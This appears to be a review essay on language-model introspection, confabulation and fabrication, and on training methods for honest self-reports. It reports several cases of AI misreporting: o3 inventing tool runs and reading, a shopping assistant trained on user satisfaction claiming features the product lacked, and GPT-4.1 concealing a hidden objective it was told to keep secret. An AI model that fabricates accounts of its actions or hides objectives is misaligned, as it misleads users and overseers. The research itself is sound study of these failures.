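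The model seems to pick up the correct name while it is replying. In the main experiment, the injection continued during the reply and pushed the model towards words related to the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the user's message, Qwen noticed about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the later layers. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct names could take more than 40. The model may therefore notice something odd and begin to answer before the continued injection leads it to the concept.

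Lederman and Mahowald think the model does detect an irregularity but then makes up what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. A shopper, for example, might correctly report a preference but invent the reason for it.

Their controls also give reason for caution. At some layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a setting where it did better, it answered in 29% of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so part of the effect remained after these controls, but an injection clearly made it more likely to agree with odd suggestions.

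Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. A set of "gate" features makes the model deny an injection by default. Other features respond to the injection and suppress the gates, which allows the model to say "yes". Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names suppress a default refusal to answer. Naming the concept depends mostly on different features in later layers, which fits the finding that detection and naming can occur separately.

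The same work suggests that the ability comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 42% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, false claims fell to almost zero only after the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good example answers alone did not have this effect.

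### An inner state or just an odd input?

A model's report can depend on its internal state without being about that state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, but nobody would say that it understood its own condition. Singh and colleagues argue that before calling a report introspective in the strong sense, researchers need to show that the task requires privileged access, meaning information not available from the input, and that the report comes from a representation of the model's own state.

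They tested the second point by adding a condition to Lindsey's experiment. They left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had done well at telling injections from ordinary trials, but when given only those two options, the models often called the prompt an injection too. When the researchers added a third option for manipulation by text, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen preferred to answer that nothing had happened. The models could have been reporting only that something was unusual.

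This third option makes the experiment a test of source monitoring, since the model has to decide whether an idea came from the text or from inside the model. Singh and colleagues point out that failing the test does not rule out introspection. A person can be aware of a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it this morning or made it up. Lindsey also found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while reporting a different concept that he had injected as they read it. That task may be easier because the model can tell the sentence and the concept apart by their content, whereas in the newer test the prompt and the injection both promote the same kind of idea.

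Other apparent successes do not demonstrate privileged access. In one line of research, models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict many of these labels from the input words alone. They also trained the classifier that generates the labels on randomly reassigned data, so that the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text. The models then did little better than they would have by always giving the most common label.

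They found the same problem in a task about sources. Models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured what they had learned in training, such as Paris, over a contradicting claim in the context, such as Rome. A classifier that saw only the names, not the conflicting passage, did as well as Llama 3 70B and better than Gemma 3 27B. This objection doesn't apply to Afendulev and colleagues' experiments with source reports, which changed only the stored notes and kept the text the same.

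*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed overall. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

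An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and others, described by Singh and colleagues, tested more directly whether models can report the reasons for their decisions. The researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the factors in a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately, although an outsider could not have guessed them from common sense. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers lacked this kind of knowledge about their own choices. However, the models might have stored facts about their preferences during training and reported those facts without observing any particular decision.

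### A signal that fades before the answer

Some models may detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could rely only on what remained in its cache. They then supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the model would continue with "yes".

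With a plain description of the experiment, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the summary of Lindsey's findings and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Documents of similar length about gardening or human introspection helped much less with this description.

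The model carried the signal even when it answered "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the middle layers as if they were the final one and found that "yes" became much more likely after an injection, but most of this increase disappeared in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar decline in their larger models. Macar and colleagues found that removing the pattern associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training may therefore teach models to deny having internal states, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this explanation.

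They also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine and measured how much its choice revealed, using mutual information:

I = H(concept) − H(concept | choice)

The first term is the uncertainty about the concept before anyone sees the model's choice, which is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits for nine equally likely concepts. The second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the best case, the mutual information I was 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum. The model recognised "programming" almost every time but never recognised "cats" or "bread". With the prompt that gave this result, however, the model could not tell whether an injection had happened. Information about a concept can evidently survive in the cache and influence a choice without the model recognising that someone put it there, and the researchers accept this limit on their result.

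The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient worked better than accurately describing the injection, and falsely telling the model that the researchers had retrained it worked at least as well as the accurate description. The document that made another model's self-reports more informative had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its average accuracy on trials with and without an injection from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

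### Which self-reports deserve trust?

How far to trust a self-report depends on what it is about and whether anyone can check it.

| What the model reports | How it can go wrong | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| It ran a program or read a file | It describes what a person would have done | The record of its tool use |
| It finished the task | It leaves out an obstacle | The files and results themselves |
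| It chose an option for a certain reason | It gives a reason that usually applies | Change the reason and ask again |
| It calculated an answer in a certain way | It repeats a textbook method | Its activations |
| Its answer came from the document | The document was available but had no effect | Change or remove the document |
| It is 90% sure | The rating reflects how firmly it will stand by the answer | Its accuracy on similar questions |
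| It notices an unusual internal state | It responds to an odd prompt | Trials with and without an injection |

A model's claims about its actions are the easiest to check, and a user has little reason to accept them without a record. If the record shows that no program ran, no explanation from the model can outweigh it. But a coding agent that can run programs is more believable than o3 was without tools, because its context usually contains the programs' output.

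A model's stated reasons are harder to check than its reports of its actions. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and cites a lack of experience. An employer could resubmit the application with more experience added, then resubmit the original under a different name. If only the name changes the decision, the stated reason was wrong. Asking the model to explain itself again would not reveal this, because a model relying on a general theory about hiring would give the same reason every time. Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model could not have done the task without it.

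For internal states, a denial can be worth much less than a positive report. Take Gemma's detection rate of 10.8% with no false alarms, and suppose that half of all trials include an injection. After the model says "no", the chance that there was one is:

(0.5 × 0.892) / (0.5 × 0.892 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.446 / 0.946 = 47%

A "no" barely changes the odds that there was an injection, while a "yes" would almost certainly be right. With refusals removed, a "no" would be wrong 28% of the time and a "yes" right 90% of the time. But the 90% figure depends on injections being common. If only one conversation in a hundred contained one, a false-alarm rate of 7.3% would mean that about 92% of "yes" answers were false.

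No experiment so far can check a model's description of what an injected thought felt like. Opus 4.1 once correctly named an injected concept, "algorithms", and compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. Naming the concept correctly is not evidence that the comparison was accurate.

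## Is confabulation a better description than hallucination, guessing or indifference to truth?

Claude's false account of carrying the one resembles the reasons healthy people invent for their choices, so "confabulation" suits it fairly well. An invented thesis title or a false claim about a product is harder to label. The choice of word matters because each suggests a different cause, and so a different remedy.

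"Guessing" best describes invented facts, and "confabulation" best describes invented explanations. "Hallucination" may fit some errors by systems that process sound or images. "Indifference to truth" describes the result of certain kinds of training, but not language models in general.

### The case for confabulation

Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation" because a language model has no senses and gets details wrong without meaning to deceive anyone. The only drawbacks they list are that fewer people know the word and that it is less evocative. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) add that the term is more considerate of people with psychiatric disorders. It also applies to healthy people, who often make up details when they retell a story.

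Models and people also respond in similar ways to leading questions. De Boer and colleagues give the example of eyewitnesses who falsely remember broken glass after being asked how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. A model asked to "Explain why vaccines cause autism" may accept the false premise and supply an explanation. De Boer and colleagues do not count every false answer as a confabulation. If a model repeats an error from its training text, they consider it misinformed.

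Sui and colleagues tried to measure the storytelling side of confabulation. They used a classifier trained to recognise stories to score replies in three dialogue datasets from 0 to 1. False replies had higher average scores than accurate ones in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval.

This is weak evidence about language models, because people wrote the original FaithDial replies and some of those in BEGIN. The accurate category in FaithDial also includes generic and uncooperative replies, which probably contain little narrative. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false replies, the difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but the story score explained almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004).

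A model predicts the next token by the same procedure whether its answer is true or false, so one objection to "confabulation" is that the word suggests something unusual happens when the answer is false. But the model's activations can differ between the two cases. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "known answer" features were active for Michael Jordan but not for an unknown name, so recalling a fact and inventing one can involve different computations.

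A more serious problem is that patients believe their confabulations. Without that belief, the definition covers any fluent falsehood that isn't meant to deceive. This describes a great deal of model output but doesn't explain why a model produced it.

### Guessing because guesses pay

Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrication to training and tests that reward models for answering. Their account fits the finding that GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of a set of hard questions when the instructions allowed it to decline and advised caution.

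However, people who guess usually know they are guessing. It is unclear whether anything in Claude 3.5 Haiku marked its answer as a guess when it credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper. Rewards for correct answers also don't directly explain why o3 wrote as though it had spent a weekend reading.

The same answer can be both a guess and a confabulation. The patient who gives the wrong name for the forty-fourth president may be guessing, but clinicians would still call the answer a provoked confabulation. The term "guessing" is more useful for explaining why a model answers at all, and "confabulation" for describing the plausible details it adds.

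### Indifference to truth

A student who guesses in an exam has a reason to care about the truth, since only a correct answer earns a mark. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech that lacks this concern, unlike lying, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people are what make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

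In 2024 the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. They reasoned that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so does not intend to convey truths, or has intentions that its design directs towards producing convincing text. They called its output "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They were less sure that it was "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

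The second half of this argument depends on how developers train a model. Rewarding correct answers pushes its output somewhat toward truth, at least where graders can check it. The argument is much stronger if developers reward convincing answers regardless of accuracy. *The Polite Liar* (2025) calls the result of such training "bullshit without bullshitter".

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into something they could measure. They asked models multiple-choice questions and treated the probability of an answer as the model's belief. They then compared these beliefs with what the model claimed:

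BI = 1 − |r|

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

BI is the "Bullshit Index", and r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. The average belief is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

Suppose a sales assistant answers ten questions about whether a product has a certain feature. It gives five of the features a probability of 90% and the other five 10%, so σ is 0.4. If it claims only the five likely features, r is 1 and the index is 0. Now suppose it also claims four of the unlikely ones:

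r = (0.544 − 0.10) / 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.33

BI = 1 − 0.33 = 0.67

If the model claimed only the five unlikely features, r would be −1 and the index would again be 0. Liang and colleagues would call this lying, because the claims depend on the model's beliefs but reverse them. An honest mistake also gives a low index, since the model claims what it "believes". The index therefore distinguishes bullshit from confabulation, provided that a multiple-choice answer is a fair measure of belief.

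The researchers used a simulated shop in which an assistant based on Llama 3 8B helped a customer who wanted a particular feature. The assistant's information about the cheapest product either confirmed the feature, ruled it out or did not mention it. The researchers compared the model before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

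| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the model's information and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Its answers to the multiple-choice questions worsened much less, so training seems mainly to have changed what the model claimed. "Indifference to truth" describes this behaviour well, and better than "confabulation" does. But the model was small and its training deliberately rewarded satisfaction, so the result doesn't show that other models are equally indifferent.

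### Can a program be indifferent?

Some critics think "bullshit" cannot apply to a language model. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* calls this use of the word a category error, because Frankfurt was writing about speakers who can know things and take responsibility for what they assert. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also objects to applying the concept to something that is not an agent.

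Something that can't say anything can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Wind in the trees, for example, can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. To avoid this problem, Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning attitudes. A model does it when it responds to a request for facts with a statement it has not assessed for truth or falsity.

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event. ChatGPT's account placed the fall in the summer of 1992 and said that Major climbed out with a good-natured smile and joked about it in later interviews. A month later, ChatGPT replied to the same request that it knew of no such incident. Fisher had the impression that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, although other users could still get false accounts with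 similar prompts.

On Fisher's definition, a model that checks its answers against a source is not bullshitting, even if the source is poor and the answer is false. Whether a model bullshits therefore depends on how that model works. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal is a borderline case, because it depends on whether a name is familiar, not on whether a particular answer is true. Still, it is a reason to doubt that every language model is indifferent to truth by design.

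The objection about minds applies to the other words too. Hallucinating means having an experience, confabulating normally means believing something false, and guessing usually means knowing that one is unsure. Even "fabrication" can suggest deliberate invention, which is one reason Sui and colleagues prefer "confabulation". Researchers can avoid the problem by defining their terms through behaviour, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they defined confabulations as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details. But such a definition loses the comparison with patients that made the clinical word attractive.

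"Confabulation" also suggests damage. Smith and colleagues compare a language model to a person whose left hemisphere dominates after damage to the right one, and human oversight to the missing right hemisphere. This comparison poorly fits patients who act on their confabulations, whose damage usually involves the orbitofrontal cortex. And a model fabricates while working as its training shaped it, without having lost a checking system.

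Berberette and colleagues would replace "hallucination" with several psychological terms, including suggestibility and the availability heuristic, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. But one of their examples doesn't fit any of the words in this dispute very well. ChatGPT gave 12 as twice the derivative of 3x², when the answer is 12x. "Calculation error" describes this mistake adequately without implying anything about perception, memory or belief.

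### Hallucinations can be source errors too

Psychologists distinguish confabulation from hallucination less sharply than some writers, who call confabulation a failure to track where information came from and hallucination a failure of perception. In 1990 Richard Bentall proposed that people hear voices when they mistake something from their own mind, such as inner speech, for a sound from outside. He argued that experiences are not labelled as real or imaginary, so people have to infer which they are. Johnson and her colleagues give much the same account of memories.

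Garrison and colleagues note that healthy people's externalisation bias runs in the same direction as hallucinations and some confabulations. According to *Hallucinations*, this bias is stronger in people who hallucinate, partly because they make poor use of memories of mental effort. *Cognitive Attachment Model of Voices* calls the evidence for Bentall's theory strong and cites a meta-analysis in support.

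Later results are less favourable, at least for people without a psychiatric diagnosis. Moseley, Aleman and colleagues (2021), in *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*, tested 1,394 people in laboratories and online. In one task, participants heard some words through headphones and imagined hearing others, then said which were which. People who reported more hallucinatory experiences were no more likely to mistake an imagined word for one they had heard, but they were more likely to report speech in a burst of noise that contained none.

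*Intentional inhibition but not source memory is related to hallucination-proneness* also found no link between source memory and hallucination-proneness in university students. It suggests that trouble separating oneself from others may distinguish people who need psychiatric care from those who have unusual experiences without needing it. *Testing continuum models of psychosis* found no reduction in source monitoring among healthy people prone to hearing voices. These studies don't rule out Bentall's explanation for patients.

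The tendency to hear speech in noise has held up better. *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) combined 15 studies with 1,391 participants. Patients who hallucinated were more inclined to report a voice than patients who did not, by 0.88 standard deviations. The corresponding difference in people without a diagnosis was 0.43. Only five of the studies involved patients, 210 in all, and the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find the opposite.

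Researchers also disagree about what the noise task measures. Someone who reports a voice may have mistaken their own inner speech for a sound, which would be a source error, or may have expected to hear speech. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* objects more broadly that the mind may have no general system for testing whether something is real, and may only check whether an experience fits particular expectations.

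Evidence of a source failure in a language model would therefore not favour "confabulation" over "hallucination". A model that mistakes its own guess for something the user wrote is, if anything, closer to Bentall's description of hearing voices, since it attributes something it produced to someone else. In people, the two conditions differ in whether the false content seems to be a present event or a memory. The experiments on source reports do not establish that it seems like either to a model.

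### Sounds and objects that aren't there

The argument that models do not perceive is weaker for systems that receive sound or images. De Boer and colleagues consider "hallucination" a reasonable term for the words that the transcription system Whisper inserts when nobody has spoken. These insertions may repeat a phrase endlessly or switch to another language. In a study they cite, 38% of the insertions contained harmful content such as violence or stereotypes.

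People who hear voices also report repetition and threats. De Boer and colleagues stress that the causes differ, because Whisper's violent phrases come from patterns in its training data, not from fear or inner speech. The resemblance in how the errors arise is more interesting. Whisper makes more of them when the sound is weak or unclear, and people who hallucinate are more likely to hear words in ambiguous sounds. One theory of human hallucination is that expectations override weak sensory evidence.

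Image-reading models are a harder case because they can misread a picture. Software turns the picture into activations that the model processes together with the text. Suppose a model mentions a toaster when describing a photograph of a kitchen that has none. If it mistook a bread bin for a toaster, the closest clinical word is "illusion", which *Hallucinations and related concepts* defines as a perceptual distortion of a real stimulus. If the activations from a bare counter represent a toaster, "hallucination" fits fairly well.

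The model may also mention a toaster only because kitchens usually have one. That would be an inference from general knowledge, much like the invented details in a confabulation. Researchers could test this by removing the photograph. If the model still described a toaster, the photograph would not be needed to explain the error. In a similar OpenAI test, the charts were missing, so o3's confident answers could not have been misreadings.

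Removing the picture doesn't settle every case, because an unclear picture and a strong expectation can together produce an error. According to the expectation theory, human hallucinations arise from the same combination. "Hallucination" is therefore most defensible when changing the picture changes which absent object the model reports. Even then, the word describes how the error arises and doesn't imply that the model sees anything.

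### A clinical typology for one small model

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applied Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to a language model. It used 200 answers to trivia questions from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. Three measurements stood in for clinical observations:

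- how concentrated the model's token probabilities were, for confident delivery
- how much the model elaborated, for storytelling
- the gap between its stated and actual confidence, for poor self-monitoring

The researchers used these to sort the answers into six categories. Their labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on 50 examples, scoring 0.71 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

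With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. The researchers classified 29% of its answers as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. Reasoning produced more correct answers and far more false ones, and accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from about 10% to 17%.

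The word "spontaneous" is doubtful here. Every answer followed a direct question, so a clinician would call all the false ones provoked. The study used the word for false answers that were confident and elaborate. That treats spontaneous confabulation as a stronger form of provoked confabulation, contrary to Nahum and colleagues' findings in patients. A model answering trivia questions also has no opportunity to act on a false belief.

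One very small model is also weak evidence about language models in general. If half of the 200 answers came from each condition, the margin of error on the 66% is about 9 percentage points. More importantly, a model that gets at most 17% of trivia questions right lacks most of the facts it needs, so larger models might respond to reasoning quite differently. The study does establish that changing a single setting can switch the same model from mostly refusing to mostly fabricating, and nothing like this happens to patients with brain injuries.

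### Comparing models with patients

The comparison between models and patients looks different depending on which feature of confabulation one considers.

| Feature | Patients who confabulate | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Personal past | Often misplace or distort events from their own lives | Have no life to remember, and mostly fabricate facts about the world |
| Damage | Have brain damage or a disease that affects memory | Have lost no earlier ability |
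| Conviction | May act on a false belief | Often state high confidence, which tracks accuracy poorly |
| Correction | Often keep the belief despite the evidence | Often give way, sometimes when they were right |
| "I don't know" | Most say it about things that do not exist | May describe invented things in detail |

The closest thing a model has to a personal past is the record of its own work. Some chatbots also store notes about a user between conversations, but de Boer and colleagues point out that these don't form a continuous memory of the model's own history. o3's stories about its MacBook and its weekend of reading look autobiographical, but they can't be distorted memories because the events never happened. Patients who confabulate, in contrast, nearly always build their stories from things that happened to them.

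Models and patients are hard to compare on conviction and response to correction because a model's training affects how it responds when challenged. Harnad (2025) argues in *On LLM “Hallucination” vs “Confabulation”*, a published conversation with Claude, that "confabulation" is the better word, but that patients feel something when they meet a contradiction and models do not. He mentions Clive Wearing, a man with severe amnesia who could become violent when people confronted him with evidence of his memory loss. Claude, by contrast, admits its mistakes at once and apologises.

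Claude admitted the fault when Harnad objected to flattering phrases that his settings prohibited, but it kept returning to them. Other models don't always give way. o3 defended its false claim to have tested a prime number, and Gemma 3 12B tended to stick to an answer it could see. A model can thus resemble a stubborn patient in one conversation and an unusually compliant one in another.

Patients and models differ most in how readily they say "I don't know". Most of Nahum and colleagues' patients invented nothing when asked about things that do not exist, but Llama 3 8B listed symptoms for an invented disease, and the Polish models almost never declined to describe invented athletes. These models therefore fit the description "filling gaps" better than most patients in that study did, although people often justify the word "confabulation" by saying that models fill gaps as patients do.

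These results come from different questions and instructions, so they can only be compared roughly. Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, propose giving people and language models parallel tasks with ambiguous or misleading cues. They predict that models will confabulate more when the cues are vague. A test of this prediction would be easier to interpret if the human participants included patients as well as healthy volunteers.

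## What does the comparison imply for honesty training?

A liar says something they believe is false, so training against lying can reward a model for reporting information it already has. Someone who confabulates has no correct answer to report. Either they have no signal that their false answer is a guess, or they have one but it doesn't affect what they say.

Training could try to connect the unused signal in the Polish models to their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Karpathy's paper is harder to fix this way, because the model would first need a better signal. Without one, a reward for admitting ignorance could teach a model to hedge every answer, which would not help users identify the false ones.

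### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 0, the threshold is 0, so any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. With k = 3, the threshold is 3/4. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 points when k = 0 and 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points when k = 3.

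Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and decline when they are heavily penalized.

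Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini.

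The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Explaining the incentive therefore doesn't remove overconfidence in a model whose training rewarded something else.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) builds the penalty into training through a method called Reinforced Hesitation. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. By the formula above, a model should then answer a homework question if it is more than 50% sure and a medical one only if it is more than 99% sure.

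The formula assumes p is known, but a model can follow the rule only as well as it can estimate p. When GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of a set of hard questions, it lost more right answers than it avoided wrong ones. A higher penalty would have made it more cautious without making it better at recognising its mistakes.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence rating with each answer and rewarded it for both. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is:

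reward = a − (q − a)²

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model scores highest when its confidence is accurate. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence and 0.27 if it reports 90%. Rewarding calibration alone would be risky, because a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

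The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions that each required information from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. The table compares the results on this task with averages over six other sets of questions.

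| Training | Accuracy on this task | Calibration error on this task | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the usual reward made calibration on other tasks slightly worse, while the combined reward roughly halved the calibration error, to 0.21. That is still a large error, and on unfamiliar tasks the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

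Even after training, the ratings were also only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the training task, their AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69. Training mainly brought the model's overall confidence into line with its accuracy.

Prompting a model to reason about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than training it with the combined reward. The prompt reduced the conventionally trained model's calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning. Feedback on individual answers is not enough either. In the word-pair experiments, Llama 3.3 became more accurate with feedback, but its confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct.

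The better ratings need not come from self-observation. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to judge the conventional model's answers from the question and the written reasoning. On the training task, the classifier did nearly as well as the self-rating model, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On the other tasks, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the self-rating model. Using the same network to answer and to rate may therefore give some advantage, although the two systems were also trained differently.

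In a version for mathematics, the researchers first had the model imitate 500 worked examples with written assessments of uncertainty. Its calibration improved further, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this step. The researchers suspect that imitating the examples made the model forget things it had learned.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Developers often fine-tune a model on example answers, some of which contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues studied the effects of training a model on such facts. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, fabrication fell at first and later rose. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that other controlled studies found more fabrication after such training, both in long answers and when only some of the claims in an example were new to the model.

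*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates the effect of unfamiliar facts from that of fine-tuning itself. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format and reached 93% accuracy on questions held back from training. As it began to learn the unfamiliar facts, accuracy on those questions dropped by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the training without the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed stable.

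One explanation is that such examples teach a model to answer confidently even when it has no basis for the answer, because training rewards it for producing the example's answer either way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the examples that were unfamiliar in training. If so, replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know" should teach the model to decline unfamiliar questions.

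The other explanation is that new facts interfere with old ones. This better fits the drop on held-out questions, which the paper on the 2026 experiment describes as forgetting. It also fits a finding that the names in newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, somewhat like the intrusions people produce when they recall a list. A model with this problem has become worse at producing facts it could produce before, not just more likely to guess. Training it to say when it doesn't know would limit its false answers but not restore those facts.

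To address both problems, researchers have proposed keeping only fine-tuning examples that match what the model already knows, teaching the missing facts first through further pretraining, or limiting how much fine-tuning can change the weights that store facts.

### Rewarding admissions

OpenAI's confessions method, published in December 2025, has a model give its normal answer and then write a separate confession about whether it did anything wrong. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, so admitting a shortcut doesn't lower its reward. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained this way rarely failed to confess misbehaviour.

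Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level questions. The assistant gave a wrong answer in half of them, but always replied truthfully when the user asked whether its answer had been true. The researchers then gave the model a hidden objective alongside an ordinary task, told it to keep the objective secret, and questioned it afterwards.

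Before this training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards, its replies could be used to tell runs with a hidden objective from runs without one, with an F1 score of 0.98, and the model made a false admission in at most 1% of runs without one. Further questions elicited between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. The training didn't make the model any less successful at pursuing the objective.

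These results are about lying, because nothing in the experiment required the model to recognise an error it had made unknowingly. The hidden objective was in the model's context the whole time, so an honest reply only required the model to stop concealing it. The model also admitted to the objective whether or not it had achieved it, which suggests that it was reporting its instructions rather than its actions. The training questions were also easy enough that GPT-4.1 probably knew the right answers.

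Confessions have the same limit, because a model can't reliably confess that it invented a thesis title if it has no sign that the title is a guess. Skipping a test is different, since the model can confess to that if its context contains no test run.

Training a model to make admissions can also affect its ordinary answers, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting only in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off during the model's main task, so training it cannot change how the model does that task.

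### Does the report follow what happened inside?

Training could make self-reports more accurate without making them change when the internal state changes, as Lindsey requires. Someone who has just run upstairs can estimate their pulse at 120 from knowing how running upstairs affects people's heart rates. A researcher could test whether they can feel their pulse by giving them a drug that slows the heart and asking again.

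A first test of a trained model is whether it explains itself better than another model can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) inserted patterns from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into several models and trained each to describe the kind of text that produces them. For a pattern that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description would be "city names". Another model graded the descriptions out of 100. A trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, a trained Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and Llama 3.1 8B without this training scored 40.1.

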